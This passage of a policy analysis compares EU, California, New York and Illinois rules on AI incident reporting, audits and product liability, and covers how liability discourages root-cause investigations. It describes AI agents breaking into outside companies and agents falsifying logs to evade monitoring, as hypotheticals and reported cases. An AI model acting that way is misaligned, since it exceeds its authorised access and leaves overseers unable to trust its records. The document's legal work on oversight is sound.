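The Illinois audit covers compliance with Section 10, which contains the framework rules. Incident reporting is in Section 15, so on a literal reading the auditor does not have to check whether the company met the 72-hour deadline. But Section 17, on accepting federal rules as equivalent, refers to audits of "critical safety incident reporting", which suggests that lawmakers expected auditors to examine reporting too. Either way, the auditor can examine how the company responds to critical safety incidents, because the framework must cover this.

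Suppose a framework promises to review the risk assessment within 30 days of every severe security event, and the company records 60 such events in 2028. The auditor picks 20 at random. If staff skipped the review in six of the 60 cases, the sample has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. For each event, the auditor could ask:

- **Was the classification honest?** The auditor compares the logs with the company's reasons for treating the event as too minor to report.
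- **What changed in the risk assessment?** The versions from before and after the event should show which assumption the company dropped or kept, and why.
- **Does the repair exist?** The auditor checks the system in use, since a closed entry in the company's task list proves little.
- **Did the fault return?** A second event with the same cause suggests that the first repair treated a symptom.

If 18 of the 20 reviews end with the same sentence, "no change required", the company may have formally kept its promise without learning anything. The auditor should then ask for the evidence behind several of those conclusions. It should also search the raw alerts for events missing from the list of 60, because sampling the list cannot reveal them.

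SB 315 gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied", explain material deviations and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The attorney general could use the findings as evidence that the company broke its own framework.

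SB 315 does not clearly require the auditor to judge whether a risk assessment was correct. Checking only that a review took place is cheaper and easier to defend, so a company that wants a favourable result may prefer an auditor who does just that. The law bans financial interests between the company and the auditor, and payment that depends on the result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

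### The EU and the three states compared

The EU column below covers models with systemic risk, whose providers are already bound.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident; under the Code, this includes a serious cybersecurity breach | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger |
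| Recipient of the main report | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Investigation | Root-cause analysis under the Code | Only if the framework promises it | Only if the framework promises it | Only if the framework promises it |
| Correction | General duty to mitigate systemic risk; the Code adds restriction or withdrawal if the risk is unacceptable | Only if the framework promises it | Only if the framework promises it | Only if the framework promises it |
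| Reassessment | Under the Code, if the incident undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | Yearly framework review; more only if promised | Yearly framework review; more only if promised | Yearly framework review from 2028; more only if promised |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

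The EU requires much more than the three states do after the first report, but mostly through the Code, which not every developer has signed. For high-risk systems, Article 73 itself will require investigation and correction.

The penalties differ even more. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, California's maximum penalty for one missed report is 0.005% of revenue, compared with 3% in the EU.

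### An agent breaks into a company and injures no one

Suppose the coding agent breaks into the logistics company in March 2028, when all three state laws fully apply. Nobody is hurt, but the agent copies delivery addresses and the company spends $2 million securing its network.

In the EU, a signatory of the Code would have to report the breach within five days, explain its root cause and possibly reassess the risk.

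The developer would probably not have to report the incident in any of the three states. The agent entered another company's network, so nobody gained access to the model's own weights. The developer may have lost control of the model, but this caused no injury. A cyberattack without human oversight is on the list of catastrophic conduct, but the damage was 0.2% of the $1 billion required.

The answer could change if the agent altered its activity log to hide the break-in from the developer's monitoring. Such deception can qualify as an incident even if it harms no one, and it happened during a customer's work, not in a test. The developer would have to decide whether the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. It could argue that hiding a $2 million break-in shows little about the risk of a billion-dollar one. A state could reply that a model able to hide from monitoring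 could also hide a much larger attack. The state's argument seems stronger if the agent's method would work elsewhere. If the event qualified, the developer would have to report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours and to California within 15 days.

Even without a duty to report, the developer would have to keep any promise in its framework to investigate break-ins. But the attorneys general might not know there was anything to enforce, because they would receive no incident report.

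### Why no known breakout has clearly qualified

Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws. Only California's law, SB 53, could have required a report in 2026, but the same reasoning would apply in New York and Illinois. In the best-known cases, agents entered outside systems and took passwords or files, but nobody is known to have died or been injured, and no published estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. SB 53 probably did not require Google to tell California any sooner.

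The word "clearly" matters in the Hugging Face case. Some of OpenAI's agents had logged one command while running another, which could count as deception to subvert monitoring. OpenAI could not easily rely on the exception for tests, because it had designed the exercise to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. But the false entries that METR found were small, obvious trials, so they are weak evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk, even if the agents' wider behaviour was alarming.

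California keeps incident reports confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one without the public knowing. The state's first summary could show whether any developer reported an incident in 2026, but it will not name companies.

The narrow definition keeps a small state office from having to sort through every agent's mistake, and it fits the California Legislature's aim of learning about the most serious dangers without burdening smaller companies. But it also excludes most breakouts that injure no one, even though these are the least harmful opportunities to find a fault before it contributes to a catastrophe.

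California has not made this easy to correct. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to three definitions every year, but "critical safety incident" is not one of them. New York's office and the Illinois agency can recommend changes to any part of their laws in annual reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029.

### Federal pre-emption and the White House accord

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. SB 53 expressly gives way where this happens. Congress has discussed at least two proposals that would do it:

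- **A House draft of June 2026.** Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) names the sponsors as Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".
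- **A Senate draft of September 2026.** Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

Neither the House draft nor the Senate proposal seems to have become law by early December 2026, so the three state laws remain intact. Under the House draft's wording, a state could still argue that a duty to report harm from a released model does not target the model's development. Depending on its final text, the Senate proposal might do more than the state laws to make companies correct faults, because a developer that ignored a known danger could breach a duty of care.

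The California, New York and Illinois laws each allow a developer to follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's own if the state has recognised the federal rules as at least substantially equivalent. New York would still receive copies of the reports. Illinois would recognise only a federal system that includes comparable independent audits.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so it does not displace the state laws. President Donald Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its title is "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets the accord as a decision to keep relying on self-regulation.

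Three of the accord's four steps are internal controls, an independent external auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that evaluates the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). These steps could bring independent audits to the signatories before the Illinois requirement starts in 2028, and put bad findings in front of directors who can order a repair. But none of the three requires a company to report, investigate or correct a particular incident, and Trump called the accord only "morally binding".

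The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. A federal audit law would not let developers skip the state reports unless federal law also required incident reports at least substantially equivalent to the states'.

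## Liability and the incentive to investigate too little

The maker of the stroke tool that misses 13% of women's strokes has a reason not to investigate the cause too closely. Suppose an investigation finds that the company trained the model mostly on scans of men, and that an engineer had warned about this before the launch. A report of these findings would help the company repair the tool and other manufacturers avoid the same mistake, but it would also help the paralysed patient in Munich sue the company.

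Device law requires an investigation, but the company largely decides how deeply to investigate and what to record. The company could conclude only that "the model failed to detect the stroke", which is true but of little use to an engineer or a claimant.

Deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident can strengthen the incentive to investigate too little. If OpenAI had not reviewed its old runs, it would not have found the Medicare breach and so could not have reported it late.

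### What the new product liability rules cover

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

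Liability does not depend on fault. The injured person must prove the damage, a defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but its own ignorance is no defence. Under the preamble, as published by the Council of the European Union (2024), the test is whether the most advanced knowledge accessible would have revealed the defect, whatever the company itself knew. The stroke company therefore gains no legal advantage by failing to compare its results for men and women, though it may still gain in practice if nobody else makes the comparison.

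Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, the loss of private data, or damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm. The stroke patient can claim, but the logistics company whose network the coding agent entered cannot. The job applicants whom the screening tool rejected also cannot claim, because discrimination is not one of these harms.

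### Which rules punish silence and which punish candour

| Rule | Provider that investigates and repairs | Provider that stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Court-ordered disclosure (Article 9) | May have to give the claimant its root-cause report | Has no report to give, but must disclose relevant logs and other evidence it holds |
| Presumed defect if a defendant fails to disclose evidence (Article 10) | Avoids this by disclosing | Faces it only for evidence that exists |
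| Presumed defect after a breach of mandatory safety rules (Article 10) | Its own report may prove the breach | The claimant must prove the breach another way |
| Recalls (Article 7) | The court takes the recall into account | There is no recall to consider |
| Missing safety updates (Article 11) | Supplies the update | Cannot argue that the defect arose after the sale |
| Three-year limit for claims (Article 16) | Publishing the findings can start the period | Claims can stay open longer, normally for up to ten years |

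A claimant who wants documents must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court then orders only what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. Article 9 has no exception for incident reports. According to the preamble, a company may have to create a new document by compiling or sorting the evidence it has, so a court could make the stroke company break down its results by sex. But sorting existing evidence is far more limited than a new investigation and cannot recover deleted logs.

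A company therefore risks a presumption against it if it hides a report, but not if it never wrote one. Another presumption partly closes this gap. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. According to the preamble, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and claimants should not have to explain how an AI system works. A provider can rebut any of these presumptions, but will find that hard if it never looked for the cause.

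Under the directive, neither a recall nor an update is enough on its own to show that the earlier version was defective. But a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. Every copy of a software version is identical, so one candid report could decide hundreds of claims. A thorough repair can also extend liability, because a new ten-year period begins if the repair counts as a substantial modification.

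The rule on missing updates gives companies their strongest reason to act when they learn of a fault. If the stroke company learns about the missed strokes and does nothing, it can't answer the next patient's claim by saying the tool was safe when it was sold. The directive therefore puts much more pressure on companies that hide evidence or leave a known fault in place than on those that avoid finding the fault.

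### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a breach of duty if the defendant refused, which might have helped the rejected applicants. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so these applicants must rely on national rules, which in many Member States give claimants little access to the defendant's documents.

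The agent break-ins of 2026 revived the debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss, saw gaps in the law. He said they were concerned that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, maintained that the AI Act was sufficient.

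No new proposal seems to have followed by early December. Reviving the old text would do little to help the logistics company, because that text's disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and coding agents usually aren't high-risk.

### Privilege and later repairs in the United States

US courts give claimants broad access to a defendant's documents, so exceptions to that access are valuable to defendants. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes two. Attorney-client privilege can cover a consultant's communications with a lawyer who hired the consultant to help give legal advice. Work-product immunity protects material that someone prepared because they reasonably expected a lawsuit. A company therefore has a reason to let its outside lawyers hire the investigators after a cyberattack.

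Courts do not always accept this. In a 2017 case about a breach at the health insurer Premera Blue Cross, the court noted that when lawyers took over, the security firm Mandiant kept the same task, and only its reporting line and the labels on its documents changed. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) points out that an investigator who already knows the company's systems works faster, but hiring that investigator can weaken the claim to privilege.

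After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had CrowdStrike assist outside lawyers, which is a common way to seek legal privilege, but OpenAI still published a detailed technical report.

US law gives companies that make repairs more protection than EU law does. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally stops claimants from using a later safety measure to prove that the defendant was at fault or its product defective. The aim is to avoid discouraging repairs. But the rule might not keep out a report that recommends five repairs when the company makes only two.

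OpenAI already faces lawsuits in which internal incident analyses could matter. In August 2025, for example, a Californian couple sued it over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. An internal analysis of why the safeguards failed would help both OpenAI's engineers and the parents' lawyers.

The legal position is different when an agent breaks into a computer system. Fischer and Presta write that companies are mostly not responsible for such break-ins, because the main US anti-hacking law requires proof of intentional access without authorisation. A prosecutor would look for that proof in a report showing that staff knew what an agent was doing and let it continue.

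### When an investigation pays

A simple model shows how these incentives fit together. A provider that cares only about money investigates if

*L* + *p* × *F* > *C* + *D*

where *L* is the future losses it avoids by finding the cause, *F* is the fine for not investigating, *p* is the probability of that fine, *C* is the cost of the investigation and *D* is the added liability from its findings.

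Suppose, for illustration, that an investigation would avoid €6 million in losses but its cost and the added liability would come to €12 million. The developer then has a financial incentive to investigate only if the expected fine for not doing so exceeds €6 million. A €15 million fine is enough only if its probability is above 40%. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine under the AI Act is €600 million, and a probability of that fine above 1% is enough.

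The size of *D* depends on the rules of evidence. Suppose €2 million of the €12 million is costs and the other €10 million is added liability, because the victims claim €20 million and the report raises their chance of winning from 30% to 80%. If courts presumed defects more readily, so that the victims would win 65% of the time even without the report, the added liability would fall to €3 million. *D* would then be €5 million, which is less than €6 million, so the provider would investigate even without the threat of a fine.

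The model leaves out reputation, which can encourage or discourage investigation, and pressure from staff who want to know what happened. It also leaves out the benefit to other companies and the public, which can make an investigation worthwhile for society even when it isn't for the provider. It assumes the maximum fine, although real fines are often lower, and treats investigating as a yes-or-no choice.

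### How lawyers changed cybersecurity investigations

The best evidence that companies respond to liability in this way comes from cybersecurity. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

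The lawyers also worried about recommendations. One described investigators who had nine ideas for improving security. If the client adopted only three and was attacked again, a written list would show what it had neglected, so the lawyer asked for the ideas but kept them out of the report.

The worst incidents may be the least documented. Several lawyers were less likely to request a report if the client had very poor security or expected a lawsuit, and more likely if the client had been well protected. One asked for a full report only when the breach had affected nobody.

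The researchers chose many of the lawyers because they worked with major insurers, so the sample was not random. They also acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what causes it. But the lawyers were describing their own conduct, and several said that they had stopped requesting reports after a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One weakened privilege. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) adds commercial data and a validation workshop, but it also draws on 69 interviews, presumably the same ones, so it is not independent confirmation.

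The effect is probably weaker in Europe. Woods told The Stack that breach lawsuits matter less in the UK and that the extreme American approach is much rarer there, although some lawyers were trying to import it. This fits the theory that litigation causes the secrecy, and suggests that the EU's new disclosure rules could make the problem worse if claimants use them often.

AI companies could develop the same habits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, warns that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers to limit liability, and that investigators' findings then stay secret.

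Schwarcz and colleagues report that fear of disclosure had little effect on security work before a breach, even though privilege rarely covers that work. If AI companies behave similarly, liability will distort their root-cause analyses more than the risk assessments they write before release.

### Protected reporting in aviation

Aviation authorities have tried protecting people who report problems. In 1997, Denmark's aviation authority had to disclose the contents of incident reports under freedom of information law. It received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996 (Christensen, *Learning from Incidents*, 2007). In August 2001, Denmark made reporting compulsory, prohibited the authorities from disclosing reports and barred prosecutions based on them. Over the next two years, reports of operational problems rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory,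 Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

The rise does not prove that protection works, because reporting became compulsory at the same time and there was no comparison group. The earlier fall is stronger evidence because it followed a loss of confidentiality. Similarly, Moxon reports that Dutch air traffic controllers filed 50% fewer reports after three colleagues were prosecuted over a 1998 incident at Schiphol airport, even though the court imposed no punishment.

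Reports give authorities information they can act on, though more reports do not automatically make flying safer. The Danish reports showed that aircraft were at risk of entering runways without clearance, and the authority began a campaign in autumn 2002. Recorded cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006.

US pilots distrusted a reporting programme that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up in 1975, because the FAA could also punish them. From 1976, NASA received the reports and removed the names, and the FAA waived disciplinary action in most cases, according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980). The system collected nearly 49,000 reports in 2009, according to the National Academies. InvestigateWest reports that FAA officials told congressional investigators they would not otherwise know about some 95% of the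 incidents reported through this system and a related one run by airlines.

Such systems have drawbacks. By 1979, the head of the FAA wanted to end the immunity because the agency believed it hindered enforcement. Better reporting can also make safety seem to have worsened. When air traffic controllers began to report their own errors, Congress and the public at first thought errors had risen dramatically, according to a study for the IBM Center for The Business of Government.

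*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests a similar approach for reports under Article 73 of the AI Act. Its model is the EU's aviation reporting law, which combines compulsory and voluntary reports with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identifying details. But the Danish and American rules protect individuals from punishment and do not protect airlines from compensation claims. The American system also excluded accidents from the start, so it is a better precedent for near misses than for serious incidents.

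Anonymity is also harder for AI companies because only a few of them build the most capable models. Anyone who read an anonymous report about hundreds of agents attacking a large AI platform would know which company had filed it.

### What the existing EU protections achieve

The Code's recital that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing" offers little protection in court. The Code does not bind national courts, and a judge who accepts that filing the report proves nothing can still consider its statements about the training data.

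Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information, such as trade secrets, and the Code confirms that this covers what signatories send to the AI Office. This should make companies more willing to give details to the AI Office. But Article 78 binds the authorities, so a court could still order the provider to hand over its own copy of the report.

Article 87, by contrast, makes it riskier for a company to stay silent. It protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation by extending the EU's whistleblower directive to them, which raises *p* in the model. Measure 8.3 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers information about systemic risks even where nobody has clearly broken the law, but it mentions non-retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture. Neither provision helps much if a company's lawyers have kept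 the findings oral and told only a few people.

### Protecting the analysis without depriving victims of proof

Schwarcz and colleagues propose stronger protection. Courts could not order a company to disclose its response to a cyberattack, including internal messages, even if the company had shared the material with insurers or regulators. A second rule, modelled on Rule 407, could stop claimants from using later security improvements against the company. In return, companies would have to disclose standardised facts about serious breaches. In a more ambitious version, independent technology providers would preserve logs and other digital evidence for use in court.

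The obvious objection to protecting the report is that victims would lose their best proof. A patient can understand a written finding that the model was trained mostly on data from men, but can do little with ten million lines of logs. Companies might also record embarrassing facts only in the protected report.

The usual reply is that without protection the report might never be written. In the example with €20 million in claims, the provider does not investigate, and the victims can expect €6 million because they have a 30% chance of winning. Suppose the law protects the analysis but leaves the logs available, so that an investigation raises that chance to only 45%. The provider's costs and added liability from investigating fall to €5 million, so it investigates, and the victims can expect €9 million. If the provider investigated and had to disclose everything, their chance would be 80%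 and they could expect €16 million. But the provider would then investigate only if an expected fine or a presumption against it made not investigating expensive enough.

The EU can combine the two approaches more easily than the United States, because its courts can already presume a defect when a case is too complex to prove. A sensible compromise would fully protect analyses of near misses, since near misses leave no injured victims who need the proof. After serious harm, the law could protect recommendations and later repairs but leave the logs and the findings about the cause available to victims. The EU would probably have to amend the Product Liability Directive to do this, because Article 3 stops Member States from adding their own exceptions to its disclosure rules.

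Independent investigators would make it harder for a company to choose which facts are preserved. The payment card industry already requires a certified investigator to establish the facts of a breach. For AI, the law would also have to set the scope of the inquiry, since OpenAI's terms excluded the questions about training and management from METR's inquiry.

Heavier penalties deter concealment less when authorities are unlikely to discover it. If a company saves €10 million by hiding a report and has a one in 20 chance of being caught, the fine must exceed €200 million to make concealment unprofitable on average. That is above the AI Act's maximum for any company with a turnover below about €6.7 billion. Preserving logs and protecting whistleblowers would probably deter concealment more than raising the maximum fine, because they make discovery more likely. Penalties should also apply to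 deleting evidence or ignoring clear warnings, since penalizing only late reports would give companies another reason not to investigate.
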